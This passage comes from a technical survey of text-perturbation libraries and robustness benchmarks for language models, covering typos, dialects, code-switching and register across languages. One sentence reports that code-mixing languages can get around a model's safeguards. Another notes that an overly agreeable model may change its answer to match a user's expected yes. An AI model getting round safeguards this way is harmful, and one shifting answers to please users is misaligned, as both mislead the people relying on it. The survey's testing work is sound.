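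Comparisons between real and invented facts are also easy to get wrong. According to *MemoReason* (2026), some earlier studies compared an invented dataset with a different factual benchmark, so one may have been harder than the other. Others rewrote the passages in ways that could alter the sentence structure or move the evidence. *MemoReason* pairs factual and fictitious versions of the same task, so the main difference is how familiar the names are. Pairing also makes recall easier to spot, because a model that gives the factual version's answer to the fictitious version probably got it from memory.

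### Causal, temporal and common-sense knowledge

The six libraries have more entries for names and places than for other kinds of knowledge. For each kind, the table gives an edit that would test it and the closest entry in the libraries.

| Knowledge | Edit | Closest entry |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | "The pipe burst because the water in it froze" becomes "The pipe burst because the night was so cold" | NL-Augmenter denies or strengthens a causal claim |
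| Temporal | "in 1991" becomes "the year after German reunification" | NL-Augmenter and perturber change the format of a date |
| Common-sense | "The car doesn't fit in the garage because it is too long" becomes "because it is too short" | NL-Augmenter rewrites pairs of nouns |

The causal entry changes how strongly a sentence states a causal link, but has no information about whether the link exists. The entry for pairs of nouns comes closer to using common sense, since turning "club house" into "house for club activities" depends on knowing how clubs use houses. But people wrote these paraphrases for a fixed dataset, so the program can't handle pairs outside it. Some results are also awkward, such as "cell of blood".

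The garage example shows why common-sense edits would be useful. Replacing "long" with "short" changes what "it" refers to from the car to the garage, because readers know that a garage must be longer than the car inside it. TextAttack or nlpaug might make the same replacement as an antonym swap, but neither would supply the new answer to "What is too short?" Geography is better covered, since FLUKE also has a geographical test.

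### Keeping the facts and answers correct

A library that checks facts needs a table of facts, and some facts change. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022, so a list from 2020 would now produce a wrong equivalence. Exchange rates change every day. If the maintainers update the table, the same seed may give a different edit, and new scores are no longer comparable with old ones. If they don't update it, some edits become false. They could keep dated copies of the table and put the date in the question, as in "What was the capital of Kazakhstan in 2020?", but the date makes the question more specific.

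Changing a fact may also change the correct answer, which can depend on several other facts. Moving Anna from Lyon to Geneva changed the currency, but moving her to Marseille would not. The program has to look up each city's country and that country's currency to determine which edits change the answer.

*EngramEdit* (2026) uses the MQuAKE dataset, which includes this step. Each of its 3,000 cases changes one or more facts and gives the resulting answer, along with other acceptable names for it. The questions require two to four facts in sequence. MQuAKE tests methods for altering what a model has stored, but a library could state the changed facts in the prompt instead. *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (2026) builds a chain of invented facts across a table, a passage and a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts).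 Three language models each write a question for the chain, and the program picks one at random.

Invented facts can't go out of date, and the program has the correct answer because it built the chain. But a model can answer such questions from the text alone, without knowledge of the real world. The questions therefore can't replace equivalence swaps such as "the City of Light" for "Paris", which need a table of real facts that someone keeps up to date.

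## Languages, dialects and registers

Adapting an edit to another language also requires outside information about keyboards, scripts and grammar. Several libraries are described as "multilingual", which can mean they support two languages or a hundred.

### What "multilingual" means in each library

TextFlint covers English and Chinese, and in 2021 Gui and colleagues described further languages as under development. TextAttack and OpenAttack also support English and, to some extent, Chinese. HELM can swap Chinese personal names.

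NL-Augmenter has no single list of languages. Each contributor declares them in the code, with a line such as `languages = ["en"]` for English. Dhole and colleagues say that most entries focus on English, and their descriptions of the 117 transformations show how strongly:

| Kind of entry | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Written for particular languages other than English | 11 | French verb tenses, Chinese typos |
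| Multilingual or language-mixing | 9 | back-translation, replacing some words with foreign ones |
| English only, or generic code | 97 | synonyms, random capitals |

Five of the 11 entries are for Chinese, two for French, two for Spanish and one for German. The remaining entry imitates typing errors on InScript, the standard keyboard for Indian scripts. Its description lists nine Indian languages but gives the total as seven.

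Only three of the 11, the French tense edit and the German and Spanish gender swaps, change word forms. The others change characters, scripts, single words, names or abbreviations. None rearranges a sentence, changes the links between sentences or turns a request into a hint, so the gaps in the English inventory are wider in other languages. Back-translation works in 100 languages and can change sentence structure, but the tester can't choose which changes it makes.

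### Where English edits fail

Some general-purpose perturbations depend on features of English writing. Random capitalization has no effect on Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, which have no capital letters. NL-Augmenter's word deletion splits text at spaces and removes each word with a probability of 25%. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the program would treat an unpunctuated Chinese sentence as one word, and would either delete the whole sentence or, three times out of four, leave it intact.

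Another entry strips accents, which is harmless in the documentation's example, "lookèd". In Spanish, the same edit turns "papá" (dad) into "papa" (potato).

Other edits need resources built for each language. TextFlint gets its word boundaries, parts of speech and grammatical analysis from spaCy, a text-analysis package, so a new language needs a working analyser first. NL-Augmenter's Chinese synonym entry uses Chinese dictionaries instead of WordNet.

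Even with a good dictionary, a synonym swap can break the grammar. "Wagen" and "Auto" both mean "car" in German, but "Wagen" is masculine and "Auto" is neuter. Articles and adjectives have to agree with the noun:

| Original | After swapping only the noun | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Anna verkaufte den alten Wagen. (Anna sold the old car.) | Anna verkaufte den alten Auto. | Anna verkaufte das alte Auto. |
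| Anna kam mit dem alten Wagen. (Anna came in the old car.) | Anna kam mit dem alten Auto. | the same |

The first swap fails, but the second works because masculine and neuter nouns take the same articles and adjective endings after "mit". To repair the first sentence, a program needs the case of the old noun, the gender of the new one and a table of endings. If the next sentence is "Er war rot" ("It was red"), the program must also work out what the pronoun refers to and change "Er" to "Es".

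Replacing a German noun with one of a different gender can produce phrases like "den alten Auto", which a German reader would understand but take for a learner's mistake. If a model's score falls after such swaps, the tester can't tell whether the new word or the broken grammar caused the drop. The German gender swap in NL-Augmenter changes the pronoun, article and noun together, turning "Er ist ein Arzt" ("He is a doctor") into "Sie ist eine Ärztin" ("She is a doctor").

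### Typos in other scripts

MulTypo, the keyboard-based typo generator, covers twelve languages, including Armenian, Bengali, Hebrew and Tamil. Zhao and colleagues gave it a keyboard layout and a list of number words for each language. For languages other than English, they assumed that typists use the left hand for the left half of the keyboard and the right hand for the right half.

Human judges found typos based on keyboard layouts more natural than random letter changes in eleven of the twelve languages. Armenian had one of the largest gaps, with judges rating an average of 10.20 out of 15 sentences as natural, against 4.87 for random changes. In Arabic, random changes did slightly better, at 6.60 against 6.00, though the difference was not statistically significant. A keyboard layout is therefore not always enough to make typos realistic.

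MulTypo leaves out Chinese, where most typing errors have a different source. Many people type Chinese by entering the pronunciation in Latin letters (pinyin) and choosing from a list of characters. Someone who wants "再见" ("goodbye", *zàijiàn*) may pick "在建" ("under construction"), which sounds the same. NL-Augmenter's Chinese version of Butter Fingers imitates such errors using a database of 16,142 characters and their pinyin, favouring the 3,500 most common. *TokSuite* (2025), which tests how the choice of tokenizer affects models, also replaces Chinese characters with others that sound similar or are close on the keyboard.

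Chinese typos consist of valid characters, so they are more like writing "there" for "their" than misspelling it as "thier". English and Chinese typo generators may share a name but edit text at different linguistic levels.

The effect of a typo on a model's tokens also depends on the script. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) corrupted a quarter of the words in German and Arabic texts and counted the tokens that the language model Llama 2 received. German rose 10%, from 1.78 to 1.96 tokens per word. Arabic rose only 1%, from 5.43 to 5.48, because the tokenizer already cut Arabic into pieces of about one letter each. This agrees with the observation in *TokSuite* that tokenizers with whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos.

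Typo rates are also hard to compare across languages because a single word can express more in some languages than in others. The Turkish word "evlerimizden", for example, means "from our houses". At one typo per ten words, a 300-word English text would contain 30 typos, while a Turkish translation with 100 longer words would contain 10.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models and found that they were generally more robust to typos in languages with plenty of training data. Typos also did less harm to translation from English than to translation into English, where the typos are in the other language. Differences in word length, tokenization and the realism of the typos could partly explain the ranking of languages. The effects also varied by task. At a 10% typo rate, the average score of the Qwen models barely changed on an inference task but fell from over 50 to about 45 on multilingual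 reading comprehension.

*Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) uses real typos, collected from Wikipedia edit histories in six languages. All the models it tested were vulnerable to these typos. The best, mT5, had a very large training set, but size wasn't the only factor. The method works only for languages with an active Wikipedia, and it misses errors that people make in chats but not in articles.

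### Indian languages in Latin letters

Many speakers of Indian languages type them in Latin letters, with no standard spelling. The Hindi word for "not", for example, may appear as "nahi", "nahin" or "nhi". A tester who changes one of these into another is imitating a different spelling habit, not a typo.

*Beyond Specialization* (2025) tests how well models convert misspelled romanized words into their original scripts. Its test set has 100 common words from each of ten languages, altered by hand to keep roughly the same pronunciation, as in "nadead" for "nadiad" and "Teksas" for "texas". A GPT-4o fine-tuned for the task was the most accurate in nearly all the languages, ahead of IndicXlit, a program built specifically for it. Most of these errors depend on sound, so simulating typos from a keyboard layout wouldn't produce them. A library could generate them from a table of letters that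 represent similar sounds in each language, but 100 handmade words per language are too few to show how often each error occurs.

Edits in romanized text are also hard to check. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) tested four models on generating romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, and reports failures where automatic metrics indicated success. One native speaker per language scored a sample of 72 items without relying on a model's scores. Similarity scores were highest for Hindi, which has far more romanized text online than the other two. A library that filters romanized edits by similarity score therefore also needs native readers, preferably more than one per language.

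### Mixing two languages

Bilingual speakers often switch languages within a conversation or a sentence, which linguists call code-switching or code-mixing. Three NL-Augmenter entries insert words from another language. One turns "last week" into "last woche" in an English sentence. The German word is correct apart from the missing capital, but a German speaker would probably switch for the whole phrase and write "letzte Woche".

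The library also has a filter that finds text mixing languages, which Dhole and colleagues illustrate with a more natural example. It begins "Yo estaba con Esteban yesterday, he was telling me about" ("I was with Esteban yesterday..."), then returns to Spanish to describe what Esteban's wife saw in the United States. The speaker switches at phrase and clause boundaries, and each stretch follows the grammar of its own language. A program that translates random words has no information about these boundaries.

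*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) tests question answering on human-annotated texts in 16 language pairs. Models' performance fell by about 11% on average. When language models wrote code-switched text, native speakers preferred sentences in which the non-English language supplied the grammar. Models scored higher on sentences with mostly English grammar, though these were less natural. Inserting foreign words into English sentences, as NL-Augmenter does, may therefore make the test too easy.

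The same paper found that more heavily mixed text was associated with smaller losses. In contrast, *CodeMixBench* (2025), a benchmark of programming tasks, found that accuracy fell most when the prompts were most heavily mixed. The first paper used questions in many language pairs, while *CodeMixBench* asked for working code, so the difference may come from the task or from how each one mixed the languages. A transformation whose only setting is the share of foreign words can't separate these possibilities. Another benchmark with the same name, *CodeMixBench* (2025), evaluates mixing across 18 languages.

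Code-mixing is also one way to get around a model's safeguards, according to the survey *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026). A tester who checks refusals only in unmixed English would miss this.

### Multi-VALUE's rules for English dialects

The most detailed set of dialect edits is in *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022), which is separate from the general libraries. It has rules for 189 of the 235 grammatical features of English varieties that professional linguists record in eWAVE, an electronic atlas. The rules cover 50 dialects, including on average 86.6% of each dialect's features and never less than 80%.

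The features fall into 12 groups. The table gives the number of rules that the paper describes for each, with an invented example:

| Group | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 39 | Ben bought him a car. (for himself) |
| Noun phrases | 31 | Anna sold two car. |
| Tense and aspect | 26 | Anna done sold the car. |
| Mood | 3 | Anna might could sell the car. |
| Verb forms | 16 | Ben knowed the price. |
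| Negation | 14 | Anna didn't sell nothing. |
| Agreement | 11 | He speak English. |
| Relative clauses | 14 | the man what bought the car |
| Complement clauses | 11 | She went to Paris for to sell it. |
| Adverbial clauses | 5 | It's old. It runs well, but. |
| Adverbs and prepositions | 4 | Anna drives careful. |
| Discourse and word order | 11 | Where Anna is going? |

Multi-VALUE's group counts add up to 185, four short of its stated total. By either count, it covers far more grammar than NL-Augmenter, which has eight entries tagged as syntactic, word-order or morphological. It also includes clefts, which none of the general libraries lists, but uses them to represent particular dialects rather than to test clefts in general.

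A rule first checks that a sentence has the right structure, using spaCy's analysis of its grammar. One rule creates the "give" passive of Colloquial Singapore English, or Singlish. For "The car was scratched by Ben", it works as follows:

1. Take the subject of the passive, "the car".
2. Add "give".
3. Add the person who did it, "Ben".
4. Add the main verb in its base form, "scratch".

The result is "The car give Ben scratch."

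To imitate a dialect, the program goes through its features one after another and applies each with a probability that depends on how widespread it is:

| Status of the feature in the atlas | Chance of applying it |
|---|---|
| Pervasive or obligatory | 100% |
| Neither pervasive nor rare | 60% |
| Rare | 30% |
| Absent, or no information | 0% |

The "give" passive is pervasive in Singlish, so every suitable sentence gets it. It is rare in Philippine English, so about 30 of 100 suitable sentences would get it. These rates are rules of thumb, not measurements of how often people use a feature. Ziems and colleagues point out that speakers adjust their use of dialect to the situation, so a program that applies a pervasive feature every time will often use more dialect features than a person would.

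### What native speakers made of the rules

To check the rules, Ziems and colleagues recruited 72 native speakers of ten dialects and screened them with a short grammar quiz. The speakers compared about 19,000 pairs of standard and edited sentences and marked the changes that looked ungrammatical in their own dialect. The paper reports accuracy for 92 rules. Speakers accepted 55 of them every time, 74 had accuracy above 95%, and two were below 85%.

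These are good results, but they cover about half of the 189 rules. The speakers were also unevenly distributed, with 29 for Chicano English, 11 for Indian English and only one each for Urban African American English and Black South African English. Each sentence was supposed to have three judges, which wasn't possible for the two dialects with one speaker.

Errors also add up when a sentence receives several edits, so even accurate rules can produce many faulty sentences. In Indian English, only 66.1% of whole questions were free of errors, compared with 82.7% in Chicano English, which has fewer distinctive features. If each edit is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a question with eight edits has a 0.95⁸, or 66%, chance of being entirely correct.

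The speakers then corrected the questions or removed the faulty edits, producing a reference set for each of the two dialects. RoBERTa scored 81.8 on the standard questions, 77.7 on the corrected Indian English ones and 76.1 on the program's uncorrected version. The uncorrected version therefore overstated the drop (5.7 points instead of 4.1), but scores fell on both.

The largest drop was in Singlish, where RoBERTa's score fell to 68.8. No Singlish speakers took part in the check. Ziems and colleagues suggest that two dense features, missing prepositions and a construction with "one" in relative clauses, explain much of the gap. Speakers of other dialects rated those two rules at 100% and 99.7%, so the individual edits may be fine, but nobody has confirmed that the features are this dense in Singlish.

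Some errors came from dialect grammar that means something different in the standard language. Negative concord, as in "Anna didn't sell nothing", could switch a model's answer from yes to no. In many dialects the sentence means that she sold nothing, but a reader who cancels the two negatives will conclude that she sold something.

Multi-VALUE leaves out vocabulary, because Ziems and colleagues found no systematic rules for it. The atlas it draws on records speech, and linguists may spell that speech differently than speakers do in messages. No other language has a comparable resource, according to the paper, so nobody can simply repeat the method for dialects of Hindi or Portuguese.

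### Dialect edits by a language model

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trans-EnV* that rule-based edits take a lot of work to write and miss differences in vocabulary and pragmatics. They use the same atlas but have language models apply its features. GPT-4 wrote a guideline for each feature, explaining how to tell whether it suits a sentence and how to apply it. A second model applied the guidelines in random order, and a third checked after every step that the meaning was unchanged.

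The method covers 18 regional dialects, using only the most widespread features of each, and 20 varieties of learners' English. The learner varieties combine ten first languages, such as Arabic and Turkish, with two proficiency levels. Each question received about two features on average. The largest drop across seven models was 12.5% for a dialect and 46.3% for a learner variety.

Some of the learner edits are severe, such as one that turns "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" into "Joe has twice many car Robert". This removes the words that expressed the comparison, though a patient reader might guess it, and the checking model accepted the edit. A large drop in scores on such questions may reflect lost information as much as a model's weakness with learners' English. The process also simplifies vocabulary and drops questions that it can't simplify, including some on professional law,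 so the remaining questions are not a fair sample of the original benchmark.

A tester could also use a program to identify the variety of each edited text, but this is unreliable for closely related varieties. *AfroScope* (2026), a study of language identification in Africa, found that programs often confuse neighbouring varieties, such as Tunisian, Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic or different forms of Fulah. None of the 11 language-specific entries in NL-Augmenter is for a language from sub-Saharan Africa, so the library has no language-specific edits to check for those languages.

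### Random noise as training for dialects

Character edits can also prepare a model for dialects without imitating one. Srivastava and Chiang continued training Llama 2 on ordinary German, Italian and Arabic web text, either unchanged or in one of four altered versions. One version had random letter changes, another had changes modelled on the sound differences between dialects, and two had altered tokens. They then trained a simple classifier only on the standard language and tested it on dialect, in tasks such as recognising a user's intention.

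Further training beat the original model in 43 of 45 comparisons, with an average gain of 3.0 points. Random letter changes did best in six of nine settings. However, the 45 comparisons include the version trained on unedited text, which also improved. Averaging the published results by language separates the effect of more text from that of the noise:

| Language | Gain from unedited text (points) | Gain with random letter changes (points) |
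|---|---|---|
| German | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Italian | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Arabic | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The noise helped a lot in German, a little in Italian and not at all in Arabic. This fits Srivastava and Chiang's description of the data. The German dialects differ from the standard mostly in spelling, as when a South Tyrolean writes "heinte" for "heute" ("today"), while the Arabic ones also differ in vocabulary and word forms. Letter changes can't prepare a model for unfamiliar words or endings.

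Surprisingly, the changes modelled on real sound differences did worse than random ones in German, possibly because random changes expose the model to a wider range of spellings. The results come from one main model with 7 billion parameters. They all concern training, and typos that help a model learn German dialects don't test whether it understands them.

### Formal and informal style

A change of register usually affects several levels at once. "Could you inform me whether the vehicle has been sold?" and "hey did the car sell yet" differ in vocabulary, grammar, punctuation and politeness. Most library entries change only one of these. NL-Augmenter's "Slangificator" replaces nouns, adjectives and adverbs with slang, each with a probability of 50%, but leaves the sentence structure unchanged. Another entry shortens words using a slang dictionary, and its example changes "is" to "tis", which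 sounds archaic rather than casual.

The library's formality edit uses a language model. Its title describes a change from informal to formal, but its description mentions both directions. In the example, "What you upto?" becomes "What you currently doing?", which has a more formal word but still lacks "are". Other entries can rewrite a text in the style of tweets, recorded conversations, Shakespeare or the Bible. The first two are useful because they resemble how people write and talk to chatbots, while biblical style is rare in users' requests.

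One entry turns a yes-or-no question into a statement with a tag. "Did the company really break its own fleet?" becomes "The company really broke its own fleet, didn't it?" Dhole and colleagues present this as a way to add informality. The tag also suggests that the speaker expects a yes, so a model that agrees too readily with users may change its answer because of that expectation rather than the informal style.

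In some languages, register is part of the grammar. A German speaker who switches from the polite "Sie" to the familiar "du" must also change the verb and any possessives, so "Verkaufen Sie Ihr Auto?" ("Are you selling your car?") becomes "Verkaufst du dein Auto?" This change is regular enough for a rule to make, although "Sie" at the start of a statement can also mean "they". None of NL-Augmenter's German, French or Spanish entries makes this switch, although it is one of the most common register changes in these languages. FLUKE tests Singlish and casual English.

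### Translating an English suite or writing edits natively

The easiest way to test another language is to translate an English test suite, including its edited questions. Every language then has the same items, so a tester can compare scores directly. But translation tends to remove the edits. A translator who sees "Who bouhgt the car?" will normally write a correctly spelled German question. An English contraction or a passive with "give" may have no counterpart in the other language. Edits survive translation best when they change the content, for example by changing a number or adding a sentence.

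Edits written for a specific language can include errors and styles that English doesn't have, such as swapping Chinese characters that sound the same or switching from the formal "Sie" to the informal "du" in German. They require programmers who know the language and native readers to check the output. Scores are also harder to compare across languages, because a German gender error and a Chinese pinyin error aren't equally difficult.

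Testers can combine the two by translating the clean questions first and then editing each version with tools made for that language. Zhao and colleagues do this for typos by applying the same procedure to existing multilingual benchmarks, with a different keyboard layout for each language. The Arabic ratings show that this procedure can still carry over assumptions that don't fit. But the approach is a better default than translating the edits, because it keeps the questions the same and gives each language its own kind of error.

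Someone has to write the rules for perturbing grammar, dialect and register, because a keyboard layout isn't enough. Dhole and colleagues mention Masakhane as a model for organising this work. Its participants built translation benchmarks for more than thirty African languages. NL-Augmenter borrowed the idea of open participation, but most of its contributors wrote edits for English. A call for entries in particular languages, with native speakers as reviewers, would address the gap more directly than adding another generic typo function.

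## Whether results on covered levels carry over to neglected ones

The gaps in the libraries would matter less if a model that copes with typos also coped with passives, dialect and reordered arguments. The case against assuming this has four steps:

1. Robustness suites, the sets of edited tests that researchers run on models, take their edits from the libraries or choose similar ones.
2. These edits mostly change characters and single words.
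3. A model's sensitivity to edits at one linguistic level doesn't predict its sensitivity at another.
4. A good score on such a suite is therefore weak evidence about the neglected levels.

The counts of library entries support the claim about characters and words. In perturber, for example, 43 of the 59 entries that edit something work at those two levels. The other claims need evidence from the suites and the models they test.

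### Where robustness suites get their edits

Brittlebench (Romanou et al.) takes most of its word-level edits from AugLy and breaks down its results by 15 edits. Six are word-level, including typos, split words and missing function words. Three put padding around the prompt, three add material such as a persona, and three are paraphrases. Only one of the 15, a paraphrase that changes sentence structure, targets grammar.

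Researchers who write their own code often choose similar edits. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests OpenAI's models with keyboard slips and swapped letters. *LANTERN* (2026), a study of models with up to 14 billion parameters, leaves out synonyms, antonyms and broader changes of meaning. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, applies a wider range of edits to maths problems, in seven families: paraphrase, typing noise, formatting, irrelevant sentences, longer context, conflicting instructions and unanswerable questions. None of these families isolates grammar, dialect or the links between sentences.

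FLUKE and the study by Kostić and colleagues are exceptions. Both use a language model to make specified types of edit, so they aren't limited to the edits a library contains, and both test the same models on more than one linguistic level.

### How FLUKE measures sensitivity

Otmakhova and colleagues designed 17 tests. Three are about spelling, capitals and punctuation, two are about how words are built, three are about sentence structure, and two are about sentence meaning. Two others change discourse markers or add evaluative words such as "coldly", and two rewrite the text in casual English or Singlish. The last three check for known biases, such as trouble with unfamiliar names.

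Not every FLUKE test fits its label. The test for derived words replaces "killed" with "assassinated", which is a word edit by the rule used for the libraries. FLUKE has no test of endings for tense or number.

The team built the test items in four steps:

1. GPT-4o edited items from existing datasets, using one prompt template for each kind of edit.
2. A program discarded results that differed from the original by more characters than expected.
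3. Four annotators judged whether each text contained the intended edit and read fluently.
4. Annotators chose the correct answer to the edited item without seeing the original answer. The team dropped items whose answer was unclear.

This produced about 100 items for each test in four classification tasks: resolving pronouns (coreference), finding names, judging sentiment and spotting contradictions in dialogue. For two other tasks, school maths and following instructions, the researchers skipped the third step, checked the answers themselves and used only 13 of the tests.

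They then measured "unrobustness", *U*. For item *i*, let *o*ᵢ be 1 if the model answers the original correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *m*ᵢ be the same for the edited version. With *N* items,

*U* = (100/*N*) × Σ |*m*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions before and after an edit, and 8 answers change from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 2 points, but *U* is 14. Otmakhova and colleagues also count the 6 improvements because a model that succeeds only after a rewording still depends on the wording.

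*U* also includes random variation, since a model that answers the same question differently on two occasions would have a *U* above zero without any edit. This matters most for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which ran at a setting that allows such variation.

### What FLUKE found

The table gives the average *U* for six of the tests. The first four columns average eight models: BERT, GPT-2, T5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. The last two columns leave out BERT, GPT-2 and T5, which are much smaller and older.

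| Edit | Coreference | Names | Sentiment | Contradictions | Maths | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 5.5 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Capitals | 7.6 | 11.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Active to passive | 26.2 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Negation | 24.4 | 7.4 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| Discourse markers | 9.8 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Singlish | 15.8 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 12.8 |

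On coreference, switching a sentence to the passive changed whether the answer was correct almost five times as often as a spelling error did. On maths, the effect of negation stood out, and the passive barely mattered. A tester would have learned little about either effect from low spelling scores.

However, neglected levels aren't always more fragile than covered ones. Changes to discourse markers did about as much harm as misspellings in three of the four tasks that included them. With only 100 items, a *U* of 5 for one model has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 11, so small gaps between rows are weak evidence of a real difference.

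The passive may matter so much for coreference because it changes which person is the subject. In "Anna phoned Cara because she needed money", most readers take "she" to be Anna. In "Cara was phoned by Anna because she needed money", a model that tends to link pronouns to the subject will choose Cara. Maths problems rarely depend on deciding which person a pronoun refers to.

On coreference, the average for the five larger models falls to 19.6 for the passive, compared with 4.5 for spelling. GPT-5 had 9.5 for the passive and 7.1 for spelling, a difference of two or three items. Its *U* for negation was still 22.4.

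Negation scores also need to be read differently from the others, because the edit often changes the correct answer. Annotators gave a new answer to 49% of the negated coreference items and 53% of the negated sentiment items. In an example from Otmakhova and colleagues, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys play on school teams, and the question asks how many students don't. Seven students play, so the answer is 17. If the text instead says that a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys do *not* play, the answer is 7. A model that still answers 17 is wrong, though keeping the same answer would be correct if the edit had only introduced a typo.

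### Why Brittlebench seems to show the opposite

Romanou and colleagues found that word-level edits lowered scores more than paraphrases did. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word-level edit lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.49 points, and the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.38. For GPT-5, the drops were 9.32 and 5.66 points.

Part of the gap comes from reporting the worst edit in each group. There are six word-level edits and three paraphrases, and the worst of six tends to look worse than the worst of three even if the edits are equally harmful on average. The table compares the worst published drop in each group with the group's average, in points of accuracy.

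| Model | Word-level, worst | Word-level, average | Paraphrase, worst | Paraphrase, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With averages, GPT-5's gap almost disappears. The other three models still lose much more performance to word-level edits, so the choice of summary statistic can't fully explain the results.

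The edits also differ in size. Brittlebench's default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, so a 20-word question would have about ten typos. FLUKE's examples misspell a single word. In Romanou and colleagues' tests of two open models, accuracy mostly fell as the number of typos rose.

There is no common unit for comparing the size of edits at different levels. Golsefid measures most edits by how much of the character sequence changes, using the formula 1 − 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the combined length of the two texts. Adding " not" to a problem of 200 characters scores 1 − 400/404, or about 0.01, although it may reverse the answer. A passive rewrite that leaves the answer unchanged would usually score much higher.

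Brittlebench also leaves out edits that change the correct answer, which removes most kinds of negation. Its main results come from multiple-choice questions, where a model can often find the answer from a few key terms, whereas FLUKE's coreference task depends on sentence structure. On maths, where structure matters less, FLUKE's result for the passive is also small.

Surface edits can do much more harm in other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, models copied split words from the prompt into their code as names such as "numbe r", which made the code fail. These failures have more to do with how code works than with how well the models read.

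Finally, a fall in accuracy hides answers that change in opposite directions. In the example with 8 losses and 6 gains, Brittlebench's tables would show a drop of 2. Romanou and colleagues have a separate measure that catches such changes. Let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They split the variance of *Y* into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

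The second part of the variance comes from differences between versions of the same question, and its share of the total is the model's brittleness score. Suppose a model answers two questions, each in four versions. It gets one question right in all four versions and the other in two. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is between the questions and 0.125 is within them, so the brittleness score is 67%.

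The score was roughly 50% for most of the open models and above 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Each version ran only once, so random variation in a model's answers may inflate these figures. The score also pools every kind of edit, so it doesn't separate the instability caused by paraphrases from the rest.

FLUKE and Brittlebench therefore disagree about which edits hurt most, but the argument about coverage requires only that results at one level be a poor guide to results at another. Brittlebench supports this. The worst word-level edit reduced Claude Opus 4.5's performance about 17 times as much as the worst paraphrase did, while for GPT-5 the ratio was 1.6. GPT-5 lost somewhat more than Claude Opus 4.5 to the worst word-level edit but 15 times as much to the worst paraphrase, which a tester could not have guessed from the word-level results alone.

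### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić and colleagues compared how synonym swaps and changes to sentence structure affected 23 models. They used MMLU (exam questions), SQuAD (questions about a passage) and AMEGA (clinical cases, scored out of 50).

| Benchmark | Average drop with synonyms | Average drop with new structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD, word overlap with the correct answer (F1) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
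| AMEGA, points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Synonyms did more harm on all three benchmarks, but the gap was large only on MMLU. One reason may be that some synonyms spoiled the questions. In the paper's example, the question is about the psychologist Abraham Maslow and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. The synonym swap changed it to "Ladder of necessities". It also changed the wrong options, for example from "Homeostatic regulation" to "Equilibrium regulation". The rewriting model had instructions to keep specialist terms, but here it replaced them. A student who knew Maslow's theory might still pick the right option, but would have to recognise "Ladder of necessities" as a rewording of the theory's name.

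Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop caused by synonym substitution. They suggest that scale can reduce robustness. But the smallest models had little accuracy to lose. Gemma 3 270M answered 13.3% of the original questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less.

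The edits that lower scores most don't always change model rankings most. Kostić and colleagues compared the order of the 23 models before and after each edit, using a correlation that is 1 when the order stays the same. On SQuAD, the correlation was 0.93 after synonym swaps and 0.87 after structural edits, although the synonym swaps lowered scores more. A developer who uses a benchmark to choose between models might therefore need the structural test more than they would expect from the score drops.

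### Whether one weakness predicts another

The most direct test of the argument is whether models that resist one kind of edit also resist another. The MMLU drops that Kostić and colleagues publish for each model give only weak evidence of this. Across 20 of the 23 models, the correlation between the drop from synonyms and the drop from structural edits is 0.20. Including the other three, small models that scored below 50% on the original questions, raises the correlation to 0.79 because they had little accuracy to lose to either edit.

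FLUKE's results for coreference show the same problem in individual models. The table pairs models that had identical scores for spelling.

| Model | *U* for spelling | *U* for active to passive |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 7.1 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.1 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.1 | 15.8 |

Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.3. Eight models are too few to rule out a stronger link, and any link is hard to see because most of the 20 better models in the MMLU comparison lost similar amounts. The evidence is therefore compatible with a modest connection between levels, but it doesn't justify using a spelling test as a substitute for a grammar test.

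Golsefid reaches a similar result with other kinds of edit. The study expands 100 school maths problems into 4,473 tests, most of them graded by severity. For each model and family of edits, it finds a "collapse point", the lowest severity at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the unedited problems. For a model that starts at 90%, the threshold is 72%.

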